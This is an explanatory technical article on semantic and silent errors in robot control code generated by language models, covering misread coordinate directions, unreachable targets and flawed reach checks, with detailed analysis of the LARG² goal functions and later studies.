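# Semantic errors in robot control code written by language models, and why functional tests catch some and miss others

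## From an instruction to robot code, and the levels at which it can fail

Since 2022, roboticists have used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to program robots. A person types an instruction in ordinary language, such as "move the cube to the right edge of the table", and the model writes a short program, usually in Python, which the robot's computer runs. This saves programming each new task by hand, but a valid Python program can still send the arm to the left edge, or to a point half a metre beyond its reach. A *semantic error* is a fault in valid code that makes the robot do something other than what the person asked, or requires something the robot cannot do. A *silent error* is a semantic error that raises no error message and passes every check in use.

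Valid but wrong code is also common outside robotics. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, examined 557 incorrect solutions that six language models wrote to short Python exercises. Most of them compiled and ran. Those models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones fail far less often on such exercises, but compilers have not become better at detecting that a program solves the wrong problem.

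### From prompt to program

A model's training gives it no information about the particular robot and table at hand, so the prompt (the text that the model receives) has to supply it. Perez, Proux and colleagues (2023), in *LARG², Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation*, build their prompts from four parts:

- a description of the scene, with the size of the table, the objects on it and the place where coordinates start;
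- the task, in plain language;
- the signature of the function that the model must write, meaning its name, inputs and outputs, plus a comment that explains them;
- guidelines that head off frequent mistakes, such as leaving data in the memory of the wrong processor.

The code that comes back seldom drives the motors directly. It calls *primitives*, ready-made robot functions that generated code may use. Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots*, give their robots eight of them, including `go_to`, which drives to a named location, and `pick` and `place`. With primitives of roughly that sort, the cube instruction might turn into three lines:

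```python
x, y, z = get_position("cube")
pick("cube")
place_at(x, -0.35, z)
```

The code expresses "right edge" almost entirely through one signed number, −0.35. Whether that number lies on the right depends on the *coordinate frame*, the origin and axes that define the coordinates, and there is no universal choice of frame. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) includes one example in which a robot moves right along positive y and another in which a bowl is moved left by subtracting from x. In LARG², right is negative y.

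Primitives also differ in how much they do. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models, the newest from late 2025, on seven manipulation tasks. Some runs gave the models functions that look up an object's pose (its position and orientation) or propose a grasp. Others gave them only the lower-level functions underneath, such as image segmentation and `solve_ik`. The "ik" stands for *inverse kinematics*, the calculation of joint angles that put the robot's hand at a given pose. No such angles exist if the pose is outside the arm's *reachable workspace*, the set of positions and orientations its hand can attain, even if the coordinates look sensible.

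The models succeeded less often as convenient functions were removed. With only the basic components and a single attempt, no model matched the researchers' own programs, which succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. The comparison slightly favors the researchers, who could debug their programs first. A system that gave the models repeated attempts, descriptions of the scene and a library of helper functions matched the human programs on four of the seven tasks.

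The approach dates from September 2022, when two groups published versions of it. In *Code as Policies*, Liang and colleagues at Google prompted OpenAI's Codex model with import lines and worked examples, screened the code it returned for a few forbidden items such as import statements, and ran it in Python. This screening protects the computer but does not restrict where the arm goes. They acknowledged that their method assumes every instruction is feasible, and that they could not tell in advance whether a response would be correct. In *ProgPrompt*, Singh, Blukis and colleagues listed the robot's actions and the objects in the scene in the prompt. Their example plans included assertions, which check conditions such as whether the robot is close to the fridge and provide a recovery step if it is not. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) credits *Code as Policies* with crystallising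 the idea and lists successors ranging from single arms to groups of robots.

### Control programs, goal functions and reward functions

Not all of this code moves a robot directly. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), another survey, counts reward functions and specifications, as well as programs and policy scripts, as code that stands between the model and the robot's behaviour. How a semantic error affects the robot depends on which of these the model has written.

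A control program such as the three lines above issues commands that move the robot while the program runs. If a sign is wrong, the robot puts the cube on the wrong side within seconds, and anyone watching can see the mistake.

A *goal function* only returns the target position of an object, such as three coordinates for a cube. In LARG², the object is moved by a policy, a neural network that turns the current state of the arm and the cubes into joint movements. Perez and colleagues had trained it beforehand to carry cubes to whatever goal it receives. The policy receives only the coordinates, not the instruction. So if the goal function returns the left edge for the instruction "right edge", a good policy will move the cube to the left edge, and the result will count as a success by any measure of distance to the goal.

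A *reward function* does its work earlier, during training. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, and the reward function is the code that scores the robot's behaviour along the way. Perez and colleagues split theirs into a sum:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{fixed}} + R_{\text{generated}}$$

Engineers wrote the fixed part of the reward function, which rewards the gripper for approaching and lifting the cube and penalises large movements. The language model writes the task-specific part, which scores how close the cube is to its goal, and also sets the goal position. If that position is wrong, the policy learns to move the cube to the wrong place. The reward function no longer runs after training, so inspecting the code on the robot won't reveal the mistake.

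### Where a failure shows

Hu and colleagues sorted failed programs into three classes. They ran each program in a symbolic simulator, which tracks rooms, people and objects but doesn't model physics, and saved an *execution trace*, the ordered record of the actions the program carried out.

*Python errors* are faults in the code itself, such as bad syntax, an undefined name, or a loop that never ends. *Robot execution errors* occur when valid Python attempts an infeasible action, such as driving to a room that does not exist or picking up an object when the gripper already holds one. The remaining failures are *task completion errors*, in which the program runs to its end but the trace breaks one of the rules that define the task. For example, one instruction tells the robot to ask Alice in her office whether she wants lunch and, if so, to send her to the lobby. The rules require the robot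 to visit the office, then ask, and then mention the lobby only if she said yes.

The three-line cube program can fail in each of these ways. If `pick` is misspelled, Python stops. If the cube isn't on the table, the primitive fails. If the code has 0.35 in place of −0.35, every step runs without error, but the robot puts the cube on the wrong side of the table.

The classes differ in what can detect the failure. An *oracle* is whatever decides whether an observed outcome is right or wrong. The Python interpreter already serves as an oracle for Python errors, and the robot's own software often does the same for infeasible actions. Task completion has no oracle until somebody supplies one, so Hu and colleagues had to write rules for each of their 16 tasks. The usual headline score, *pass@1*, depends on these rules because it is the probability that a single generated program is judged correct.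 They estimated it from 50 programs for each of 80 prompts, and laxer rules would have raised it without any change to the programs.

Other researchers classify these errors differently. *Programming Language Techniques for Bridging LLM Code Generation Semantic Gaps* (2025) describes a hierarchy from syntax errors through runtime failures to functional faults, and counts undefined variables as "semantic" errors. The narrower definition, which excludes them, is more useful for robots because Python itself detects an undefined variable as soon as the line runs. In *Forgetful Large Language Models*, Chen and Huang (2023) use two classes: interpretation errors, which the interpreter catches, and execution errors, which appear only in the outcome. They asked three models, ten times each, to program an arm to pick up a cylinder, pour its contents into a beaker and put it back. All 30 programs failed,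 and Chen and Huang recorded no interpretation errors in 25 of them.

*ProgPrompt* reports a similar gap. In a simulated household, 90% of the actions in the best version's plans were executable, but only 40% of runs completed the task. Because one failed action can make a whole run fail, part of the gap between these percentages may come from actions that failed to execute rather than from valid plans that were wrong. The task "make toast" gives clearer evidence, because with GPT-3 as the model, every action in every run was executable and no run succeeded. Even here, Singh and colleagues accepted only one final state per task, and they note that this can mark a reasonable plan as a failure, such as one that leaves the cooked salmon on the counter instead of the table.

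CaP-X also reports code execution and task success separately, and Fu and colleagues conclude that execution failures explain only part of the drop in success with basic primitives. Their clearest example comes from a small model asked to stack a red cube on a green one. Its program moves the gripper above the green cube and opens the gripper without first picking up the red cube.

### One mistake, different symptoms

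The same mistake can fall into different error classes depending on the robot's surroundings. Suppose a user tells a robot to come back to where it started, and the program sends it to the kitchen. In a building without a kitchen, `go_to("kitchen")` causes a robot execution error, which the system reports. If there is a kitchen, the robot drives there without reporting an error.

Whether an unreachable target produces an error also depends on the system. *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026) describes a system that reports `PathOutOfWorkspace` when a path leaves the workspace and `WAYPOINT_FAIL` when a waypoint is blocked. A program, a person or another model can act on these messages. In CaP-X, the published code of `solve_ik` runs its solver up to 15 times, stops early if the joint angles have settled, and returns the angles. It never compares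 the resulting hand position with the requested one, so unless the underlying solver raises an error, the function returns seven ordinary-looking numbers for an impossible target. In LARG², a goal function only returns coordinates, so it can return a point beyond the arm's reach without raising an exception. The policy accepts the point, and the arm never gets the cube there.

A report of failure helps only if the program checks it. Chen and Huang show generated code that stores the result of each arm movement in a variable named `success`, overwrites it at the next movement, and then opens the gripper without checking it. If the motion planner had rejected a move, the program would have stored that result and continued anyway.

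*Creating and Repairing Robot Programs in Open-World Domains* (2024) presents RoboRepair, a system that uses a language model to write a new program when the old one hits an error. Repair starts only when the robot's software or a user reports a problem. Its developers acknowledge that without a report, the robot could go on acting wrongly. Whether a mistake can be repaired can therefore depend on whether an engineer wrote code that raises an exception for it.

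### The running example: LARG²

LARG² comes from Naver Labs Europe, a research laboratory of the Korean internet company Naver. All its experiments ran in NVIDIA's Isaac Gym simulator with a Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The arm stands on a table with one or more 5 cm cubes. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo wrote the code.

Perez and colleagues had a language model write goal functions for 32 tasks. Twenty-seven of the tasks involve a single cube, and 11 of those define the target relative to the cube's starting position ("20 cm to the left of its initial position"). The other five tasks involve arranging three cubes, for example in a right-angled triangle. A second experiment used generated reward functions for nine tasks. A single policy learned all nine and received each instruction in encoded form.

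LARG² checked generated code in two ways before using it. The first was an *auto-correction loop*, which returns an error report to the model, asks for new code and repeats. LARG² ran each function on placeholder inputs and sent any Python exception back to the model. For the second check, the model wrote a *functional test*, which runs code on chosen inputs and compares the outcome with an expected one.

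The model has long been superseded, so we can infer little about current systems from its error rate. LARG² remains useful because Perez and colleagues printed their prompts, many of the generated functions and an example of the tests. This lets anyone check whether a returned coordinate matches the instruction, which few robotics papers allow.

This requires knowing the coordinate convention, which the prompts for goal functions give in the comment under the function's signature. The origin is on the floor, below the middle of one side of the table, and distances are in metres.

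| Axis | Direction | Typical range |
|---|---|---|
| x | from the bottom of the table to the top, as on a map | 0 to 0.70 |
| y | from right to left | −0.4 (right) to +0.4 (left) |
| z | upwards from the floor | at least 0.82 for a cube on the table |

The value 0.82 is the height of the table plus half the height of a cube, 0.795 + 0.05/2, because a cube's position means the position of its centre. Lifting the cube 15 cm above the table therefore gives z = 0.97. For the top right corner, gpt-3.5-turbo correctly returned (0.65, −0.35, 0.82). This position is far up the table and on the negative side of y, with the cube resting on the surface.

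In this right-handed frame, x points up the map and z points up towards the viewer, so y points left. A correct goal for "the right edge of the table" therefore has y close to −0.4. The negative sign looks backwards to anyone used to graphs on paper, where positive numbers lie to the right.

The details vary between prompts. One describes a table 0.79 m high with an x range of 0.3 to 0.90, while another gives a height of 0.78 m and an x range that ends at 0.75. The prompt for functional tests differs more, placing the robot's base at (0.5, 0.165, 0.78) and describing that point as the middle of one of the table's sides. That description is wrong in the frame the goal functions use. The numbers fit much better if the origin lies under a corner of the table.

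## Targets the robot cannot reach

A goal can match its instruction and still be useless because the arm cannot reach it. Perez and colleagues report that most failures of the goal functions in LARG² came from goals outside the arm's reachable workspace. Recognising such a goal requires knowledge about the arm that the code does not contain.

### The reachable workspace

Let $q = (q_1, \dots, q_7)$ be the joint angles of a seven-joint arm, and let $f(q)$ be the pose of the hand at those angles. The reachable workspace is then

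$$W = \{\, f(q) : q_i^{\min} \le q_i \le q_i^{\max} \text{ for every joint } i, \text{ and the arm at } q \text{ is free of collision} \,\}$$

A pose is reachable if at least one permitted $q$ produces it. Often many do, since a seven-joint arm can usually move its elbow while its hand stays still. Calculating $f$ takes only trigonometry, but inverse kinematics, which searches for a $q$ that produces a given pose, may not find one.

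Joint limits, as well as maximum reach, restrict the poses an arm can take. For the arm in LARG², Franka Emika's *Panda Technical Data* (2018) gives a maximum reach of 855 mm and limits for all seven joints. The fourth joint, the elbow, turns only between −176° and −4°, so the arm never straightens completely. Franka Robotics' *Franka Research 3 Datasheet* (2026) lists the same maximum reach for the current successor but different joint limits, so one arm may be able to take poses that the other cannot.

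Because $W$ has no simple formula, engineers usually approximate it by sampling. *PhysV2A* (2026), a system that turns videos of a task into robot motion, samples joint angles within the limits of the RM75 arm, calculates the hand pose for each sample and discards poses below the table. It trains a statistical model on up to 200,000 of the remaining poses to estimate how plausible a new pose is. The system still runs inverse kinematics along the whole path before it accepts a motion, because the arm may be unable to reach a pose that the model rates as plausible.

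A point on the table can easily lie outside $W$. The arm usually stands near one edge, so the far corners may be out of reach. Points close to the base can also be a problem because the arm has to fold up tightly to reach them. If a prompt gives the size of the table but not the arm's reach and the position of its base, the model can work out which goals lie on the table, but not which of them the arm can reach. The model may have learned a Panda's reach from its training data, but it can't have learned there where Perez and colleagues placed their arm.

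### A corner 5 cm too far away

The prompt for functional tests in LARG² does give the position of the base, (0.5, 0.165) in the horizontal plane, and the size of the table, 1 m by 1 m. It does not give the reach. For the task "Move a cube to the top right corner of the table", gpt-3.5-turbo wrote a test that puts the target at x = 0.95 and y = 0.95. The horizontal distance from the base is

$$d = \sqrt{(0.95 - 0.5)^2 + (0.95 - 0.165)^2} = \sqrt{0.2025 + 0.6162} \approx 0.905 \text{ m}$$

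That is 5 cm more than the arm's maximum reach of 0.855 m. The comparison is a little rough, because the data sheet lists the hand separately, and fingers pointing outwards would add some length. The fingers might barely reach a cube in that corner. Setting one down from above is harder, because the last part of the arm must then point downwards instead of outwards.

The test also sets the height at 0.15 m in a frame where the tabletop is at 0.78 m, so the literal target is 63 cm below the table surface and 1.10 m from the base. The intended height may have been 15 cm above the table, but the horizontal distance is too long either way.

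If the origin lies under a corner of the table, as seems likely from the numbers, the robot's reach of 0.855 m from its base covers about 96% of the surface. The remaining 4% is in the two far corners, which matters because the first four of the 32 tasks send a cube to each of the four corners in turn.

The prompt for one of the printed goal functions doesn't mention the robot's base, whose position determines whether the robot can reach the targets. The instruction asks for three cubes in a right-angled triangle, and the code returns (0.6, −0.2), (0.9, −0.2) and (0.9, 0.1) on the tabletop. The geometry is correct, and Perez and colleagues list this task among those whose goals comply with the instruction. If the base stands directly above the origin, at the edge of the table, two of the cubes have to go 0.92 m and 0.91 m away, which is too far. If it stands 16.5 cm in from the edge, as in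 the test prompt, those distances shrink to 0.76 m and 0.74 m, and all three positions are comfortably within the maximum reach.

Perez and colleagues attribute many of the failures to missing context and constraints in the task definition, and suggest either adding constraints to the prompt or using a more capable model. The first suggestion looks better, because even a more capable model cannot recover a number it was never given. StarCoder, another model they tried, wrote code for the top right corner that calls a function named `check_valid`. The function contains only comments, including "Is within workspace boundaries?", so it doesn't check anything.

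Later evidence supports this. *PhysVLM* (2025) tested models that can interpret images on 1,300 questions about physical reachability. GPT-4o scored 57.0 and Claude 3.5 scored 56.4, while a much smaller model trained for the task scored 71.0. The gap was wider on the simulated Franka arm, where GPT-4o scored 52.6 and the smaller model scored 78.1. When the general models were also given a map of the region the arm could reach, Claude 3.5 rose to 60.3 and GPT-4o-mini rose from 52.8 to 59.8. These gains are modest, so supplying the information helps but doesn't guarantee that a model uses it well.

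### Objects that the camera sees but the arm cannot reach

LARG² gives no count of failures by cause. A larger experiment does. Ying, Du and colleagues (2025), in *RoboInspector*, tested 216 combinations of task, instruction and language model, with 50 trials of each, which makes 10,800 attempts. Of the combinations, 168 used VoxPoser, a framework whose generated code builds three-dimensional maps of where the hand should go, and 48 used Code as Policies. The eight models ranged from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so all of them are now old. Ying and colleagues sorted the failures into four types:

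- *Nonsense*: the model adds explanations or import statements that prevent the code from running automatically.
- *Disorder*: the steps come in an unworkable order, for example opening the gripper before moving to the bin.
- *Infeasible*: the code demands a motion beyond the robot's physical limits.
- *Badpose*: the hand arrives at the right position in an orientation that doesn't suit the object.

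Infeasible failures occur because the camera covers much more space than the arm can reach. The simulator placed objects at random over a deliberately enlarged area, so some landed out of reach. The camera still supplied their coordinates, nothing checked whether they were within the workspace, and the model planned a path to them. The arm then moved to the boundary of its workspace and stalled there, with the action unfinished and no error message to explain why.

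*Lang2Manip* (2025) found similar problems on a much smaller scale. Its system completed 17 of 20 trials, and most of the three failures came from unreachable grasps or the language model's mistakes about poses. Motion planning tended to fail when the model chose poses near the edge of the workspace or in clutter.

Ying and colleagues also varied how detailed the instructions were. The shortest version names only an object and an action, such as "throw the rubbish". The next adds a purpose ("drop the rubbish into the bin"), and the longest adds conditions, such as the space the robot can work in. The table gives the average success rates of the eight models with VoxPoser on the five harder tasks.

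| Task | Object and action | With purpose | With purpose and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a block to a target | 62% | 71% | 78% |
| Change a clock | 57% | 65% | 72% |
| Remove a light bulb | 58% | 62% | 70% |
| Put rubbish in a bin | 50% | 59% | 69% |
| Open a wine bottle | 14% | 18% | 27% |

Three simpler tasks (grasping, moving and rotating) had no separate version with a purpose. Their success rates rose from 68–73% with the shortest instructions to 81–84% with the longest. Code as Policies gave similar results.

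More detail evidently helps, but the success rate in the last column no longer measures how often the robot did the job, because it also counts refusals. The longest instruction told the model where the robot could work, and the model could then answer in words that the task was impossible. Ying and colleagues counted such an answer as a success, which is reasonable, since refusing an impossible task is better than stalling halfway through it.

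The published counts for the rotation task with VoxPoser suggest that the effect could be large. With the shortest instructions, 87 of 400 attempts failed as Infeasible and 272 succeeded. With the longest, 28 failed as Infeasible and 325 succeeded. The drop of 59 in Infeasible failures is large enough to account for the entire gain of 53 successes. Some of those extra successes may be completed rotations and others correct refusals, but the counts don't separate them.

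The counts can also understate the problem. With the shortest instructions, Disorder often ended a run before the robot used the coordinates from the camera, so an unreachable target could not cause a failure in those runs. A repair method that raised success by up to 35% may therefore have exposed some reach problems while removing others.

### The right position in the wrong orientation

In a Badpose failure, which is easy to confuse with an unreachable target, the hand does reach its planned position. In the wine bottle task, the robot consistently reached the planned position near the cap, but only a small share of approaches lined the gripper up with the cap. In the rest, the gripper pushed the bottle away or damaged it. With instructions that included a purpose, 330 of 400 attempts failed, 193 of them from Badpose and 18 from Infeasible.

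The pose is in $W$, but it is the wrong pose, so a check that tests only whether joint angles exist for it will accept it. Checking only the position is weaker still, because the arm may be able to reach the cap from the side but not from above, or vice versa.

It is less clear how much the language model contributes to these failures. Ying and colleagues attribute Badpose mainly to the conventional control algorithm, which treats both the hand and the object as points and so ignores their shapes. If they are right, better generated code would not necessarily help unless it specified the orientation and the controller respected it. Their account also explains why longer instructions did so little for the wine bottle, since the added words did not give the controller the gripper's length.

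### Generated code that checks reach incorrectly

One remedy is to let the model write its own reach check. *EMOS* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) does this for a team of simulated household robots that includes drones, wheeled robots and legged robots. Each robot with an arm has a file describing its physical capabilities, including its workspace, which is calculated from sampled hand positions. Before a robot accepts a job, GPT-4o can write a few lines of Python to test whether the robot can reach the object.

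The check should work as follows. The robot drives to the nearest place where it can stand, which may still be some way from an object in the middle of a bed. Let $h$ be the remaining horizontal distance, $v$ the difference in height and $r$ the reach of the arm. The object is close enough if

$$\sqrt{h^2 + v^2} \le r$$

GPT-4o usually wrote this correctly. Occasionally it compared only the height difference with the reach, even though the prompt explained that both distances count. Suppose the arm reaches 0.8 m and the object is 1.0 m away horizontally and 0.3 m higher. Reduced to one line each, the two checks give opposite answers:

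```python
math.hypot(1.0, 0.3) <= 0.8   # 1.04 <= 0.8, so False
abs(0.3) <= 0.8               # 0.30 <= 0.8, so True
```

The second line is a silent error in a check. It runs, returns a plausible value and sends the robot to fetch something 24 cm beyond its reach. Because the height difference can never exceed the full distance, the faulty check accepts every object the correct one would, plus any other object at a suitable height, even on the far side of the room.

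In other cases, GPT-4o included a made-up third coordinate in the distance calculation. If the code adds its square under the root, the calculated distance can be too long but never too short, so the code may reject jobs that the robot could do. Both mistakes lead to jobs going to the wrong robot.

Chen, Yu and colleagues don't report how often either mistake occurred, but they did test the models without the numerical data needed to write a geometric check. Success at rearranging objects fell from 28.35% to 9.20% on a single floor and from 13.46% to 3.85% across several floors, so a check that is sometimes wrong was still much better than none. Even the correct formula accepts some targets the robot can't reach. It describes a ball around the robot, but joint limits and obstacles make parts of that ball unreachable, and the formula also ignores the orientation of the hand.

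### Measurements from 2026

Newer models still propose poses the arm can't reach and paths it can't follow, though the strongest ones correct most of these after receiving the results. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write programs for five simulated tasks, including hanging up a wrench and plugging in a USB-C connector. Each model then revised its program twice in response to reports from the simulator. Cases in which the motion planner or inverse kinematics found no feasible grasp, approach or path made up 16% of the failures both before and after the revisions.

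The average was steady, but the models differed. After two revisions, these refusals accounted for at most 6% of the failures of Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but between 16% and 35% of those of DeepSeek V4, Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Sol. A separate category covers failures in which the hand stopped short of the commanded pose or strayed from it. The share of failures in that category fell from 9% to 5% overall.

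These figures are shares of failures, not of attempts, and the first category includes collisions as well as distance, so they don't show how often a current model picks a point that is too far away. Hanging up the wrench caused the most trouble. Across all the final programs in the study, refusals made up 45% of the failures on this task, and in about three-fifths of those refusals the planner had rejected every available grasp. DeepSeek V4's results show how one problem can hide another. At first, 70% of its failures on this task came from not finding the object properly. After feedback fixed that, all its failures were planner refusals.

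*RoboARC* (2026), which gave seven agents physical puzzles, also groups unreachable poses with collisions and wrong targets, so it has no separate figure for unreachable poses either. Most of the failed attempts by its coding agents fell into this group or one in which the commands were adequate but the robot or the object did not follow them. The agents could locate parts to within millimetres but misjudged how far the parts extended. An agent that makes this mistake can choose a point well within the arm's range and still cause a collision on the way there.

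*Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (Yuan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the modern equivalent of Badpose. It compared thirteen models on pick-and-place tasks, using GPT-6 Astra to judge whether their proposed grasps were physically reasonable. GLM-5.3 Flash proposed an unnatural or infeasible grasp and failed to correct it in 26.2% of cases, often because it did not turn the wrist. Newer Qwen and GPT models made this error less often. Because a language model judged the grasps, the exact percentage is less trustworthy than the ranking. The software in this study also handles unreachable targets differently from the systems that Ying and colleagues tested. Its movement function checks progress after every step, stops when the arm stalls, and returns the remaining error and the reason for stopping, which the model can use to decide what to do next.

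A target can also become unreachable while the robot is working. *OpenRUA* (2026) examined 413 failed episodes in which Claude Opus 5 controlled a robot, and found some in which the robot had dropped an object out of the arm's reach. Even when a target is reachable, the path to it may be unsafe. In another case, the inverse kinematics switched to a different set of joint angles for the hand, and the resulting movement took the hand below the table.

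A mobile robot can drive to a position from which its arm can reach the object. *FEIJOA* (2026) looks for a position from which the arm could do the job and refuses to drive if it finds none. In one test, a robot had to fetch a teddy bear, but only one of the three bears in the scene was reachable. After a refusal, the language model tried another bear, and every trial ended with the robot in a feasible position.

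Refusals of this kind turn a silent error into a reported one, but they do not affect the most common failures. In the final programs that Chen, Zhu and colleagues analysed, 49% of failures were objects in the wrong place, and in 93% of those cases the program finished without reporting an error.

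## Misread directions, distances and reference points

If a program turns "20 cm to the left" into a reachable point 20 cm to the right, motion planning succeeds and the arm moves smoothly to the wrong place. Such mistakes take several forms, most of which appear in the goal functions printed in the LARG² paper.

### The parts of a spatial phrase

Many spatial instructions define a target $p$ through a reference point $r$, a distance $d$ and a direction $u$ of length 1:

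$$p = r + d\,u$$

Take "move the cube 20 cm to the left of its initial position". In the frame of LARG², where y increases to the left, $r$ is the cube's position, $d$ is 0.2 and $u$ is (0, 1, 0). Generated code can get any of these parts wrong, and some instructions don't fit the formula at all:

- *Wrong axis or sign*: the direction lies along the wrong axis or points the opposite way. A reversed sign puts the target $2d$ from the right place, which is 40 cm in this example.
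- *Wrong reference point*: the code measures from the centre of the table when the user meant the cube's present position, or the other way round.
- *Wrong viewpoint*: "left" may mean the user's left, the robot's left or the left of a camera image. If the user and the robot face each other, choosing the wrong one reverses the direction, even if the code handles its own frame correctly.
- *Dropped or altered number*: the instruction gives 20 cm and the code uses 5 cm, or leaves the movement out.
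- *Vague term*: "close" and "a bit" give no value for $d$, so the model has to choose one.
- *Broken relation*: an instruction such as "form a right-angled triangle" restricts the cubes only in relation to one another. Code can put every cube in a sensible place and still break the relation.

### The printed goal functions of LARG²

Perez and colleagues printed generated code for about a dozen of their 32 tasks. Most of these listings include the docstring, the comment that defines the coordinate frame, so a reader can check each returned position against the frame in the prompt. The table makes this comparison for seven tasks, with all coordinates in metres.

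| Task | Instruction | Position returned (x, y, z) | What the frame requires | Marked as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d01 | Top right corner | (0.65, −0.35, 0.82) | x near 0.70, y near −0.40 | valid |
| d08 | Right edge | (0.35, 0.40, 0.82) | y near −0.40 | valid |
| d12 | Very close to the arm | (0.60, −0.35, 0.82) | unknown, since the docstring doesn't locate the arm | invalid |
| d19 | 20 cm above the table, 15 cm backward | (0.70, −0.15, 0.87) | z = 1.02, and x 0.15 from the cube's | valid |
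| d25 | Lift a bit, move a bit ahead | random x and y, z almost always 0.82 | z a little over 0.82, and x a little beyond the cube's | valid |
| d26 | 20 cm left of initial position | (0.20, cube's y − 0.20, 0.82) | (cube's x, cube's y + 0.20, 0.82) | valid |
| d30 | Right-angled triangle of three cubes | (0.6, −0.2), (0.9, −0.2), (0.9, 0.1), all on the table | two perpendicular sides | valid |

The function for d08 sends the cube to the left edge, 80 cm from where it should be. Minus signs are easily lost in print, but a comment in the code shows that the intended value was +0.4. The model used the maximum value of the y range for the right edge, but in this frame the maximum is on the left. The same model got the sign right for d01, so it could use the labels but didn't do so reliably.

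In d26, a single line contains two errors:

```python
goal_position = torch.tensor([0.2, cube[1] - 0.2, 0.82])
```

Here `cube[1]` is the cube's y coordinate, and subtracting 0.2 from it moves the target to the right. The line also sets x to 0.2 regardless of where the cube was. If the cube starts at (0.5, 0.1), the user wants it at (0.5, 0.3), but the function returns (0.2, −0.1), which is 50 cm from the intended position. The correct line keeps `cube[0]` and adds 0.2 to `cube[1]`.

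The code for d19 begins with a comment that correctly restates the task as lifting 20 cm and moving back 15 cm. The next lines add only 5 cm to the height and apply the 15 cm to y, which shifts the target to the right of the centre line. The docstring doesn't define "backward", but y is the left-right axis, so backward has to be along x. Anyone who only skimmed the comment would probably have accepted the function.

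The function for d25 is the strangest. These are the lines that determine its result:

```python
goal_pos = torch.randn(3) * 0.2
goal_pos[0] = max(-0.4, min(goal_pos[1], 0.4))
goal_pos[2] = max(0.82, goal_pos[2])
```

The code draws three random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. It then limits the y value to the range of the table, but stores the result in slot 0, which holds x. As a result, x and y are usually equal, so the goals lie along a diagonal line. Half of them have a negative x, which is beyond the bottom edge of the table. The last line raises z to 0.82, the height of an unlifted cube, unless the random value is already higher. That would take a draw more than four standard deviations above the mean, which happens about once in 50,000 draws, so the goals almost never require lifting the cube.

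For d12, the model wrote in a comment that the arm was at y = −0.35, although the docstring doesn't give its position. With the two base positions considered earlier, the "very close" target is 69 cm or 56 cm from the base. Perez and colleagues marked this goal as invalid.

The triangle in d30 has the right shape, since the two sides that meet at the second cube are perpendicular. But its mirror image would also be right-angled, so the code would have passed even if the model had confused left with right. Left and right also don't matter in a printed function that places three cubes 10 cm apart, because it tries random directions until each new cube is the right distance from the others, to within about 1 cm. The corner in d01 is a better test of whether the model used the frame, because it depends on both the sign of y and the direction of x.

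Perez and colleagues marked the goals of 30 of the 32 tasks as valid, including d08, d19, d25 and d26. In their main text, they report that 87.5% of the functions passed the validation test. That would be 28 of 32, so the two figures may come from different checks.

The printed code may not be the version that was scored. The paper describes the functions for d17 to d27 as taking the cube's initial position as an input, but the printed functions for d17, d19 and d25 take no input. It also describes the targets from ten runs of a function that places them on the right of the table as varied and well aligned with the task, but the printed function for d08 returns the same point every time. The compliance table could be accurate if other versions were scored. If the printed versions were scored, though, the check missed a cube at the wrong edge of the table, which a single assertion that y is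 negative would have caught.

The second LARG² experiment, which used generated reward functions, produced similar errors. Perez and colleagues marked the goals for three of its nine tasks as not matching the instruction: 20 cm above the centre of the table, on the diagonal, and 20 cm ahead of the current position.

### Errors by the model and gaps in the prompt

We can separate the model's errors from the prompt's by asking whether a careful programmer could have written correct code from the same prompt. A programmer could have done so for d08 and d26, because the docstring gives the direction of y and the function for d26 receives the cube's position. The altered height in d19 and the misplaced value in d25 are also the model's errors. A programmer could not have written correct code for d12, because the prompt says "very close to the arm" without giving the arm's position. The model's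 output could have noted this omission, but LARG² prompted it only for code.

If the prompt supplied those signatures, the missing inputs are also a gap in the prompt. Code can't move the cube 10 cm from its current position without knowing that position. The function for d17, "lift the cube 15 cm above the table and 10 cm to the right", returns (0.35, 0.1, 0.97), which is 10 cm from the middle of the table. The model had no better reference point, but it still put the target on the wrong side, since 0.1 is to the left.

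One prompt that Perez and colleagues printed for a "top right corner" task gives the y range as −0.4 to 0.4 but does not say which end is right. The model chose y at random between 0 and 0.4, so it assumed that positive meant right. That is wrong in the coordinate frame of the other prompts, but nothing in this prompt showed that. The model also chose x at random from the whole length of the table, which is wrong whichever end is the top.

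A model can't fill such gaps from general knowledge, because conventions differ. *LAP* (2026), which trains robot policies on descriptions of movements, uses a convention common in robotics datasets, in which x points forward, y left and z up. LARG² uses the same convention. The prompt in *Text-Guided 6D Object Pose Rearrangement via Closed-Loop VLM Agents* (2026) instead defines right as positive x, up as positive y and front as positive z. A model that applied one system's convention in the other would move objects in the wrong direction.

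Mixed conventions can also cause errors within one program. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit that changes the reference frame of a grasping primitive and silently breaks a later check. Their system lets the coding agent run the program in the robot's environment while editing it, so the agent can discover such a break.

### When the instruction leaves the viewpoint open

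People often leave out the frame of reference when they give instructions. *Reference-Based Manipulation* (2026) classified the commands that participants gave for moving and changing objects. Only 24.3% specified everything needed. Another 19.8% left the frame open, as in "move it to the right", which could mean the user's right or the object's. The amount was vague in 25.8%, and 30.1% omitted the point of comparison, as in "make it bigger". Gestures or shared context usually supplied the missing comparison, but a model that receives only typed text has neither.

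*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) treats an instruction as ambiguous only if the robot would have to make a hazardous guess or ask for clarification, so not every omission counts as ambiguity. Words such as "left" can make an instruction ambiguous in this sense because their meaning depends on whether the viewpoint is the user's or the robot's.

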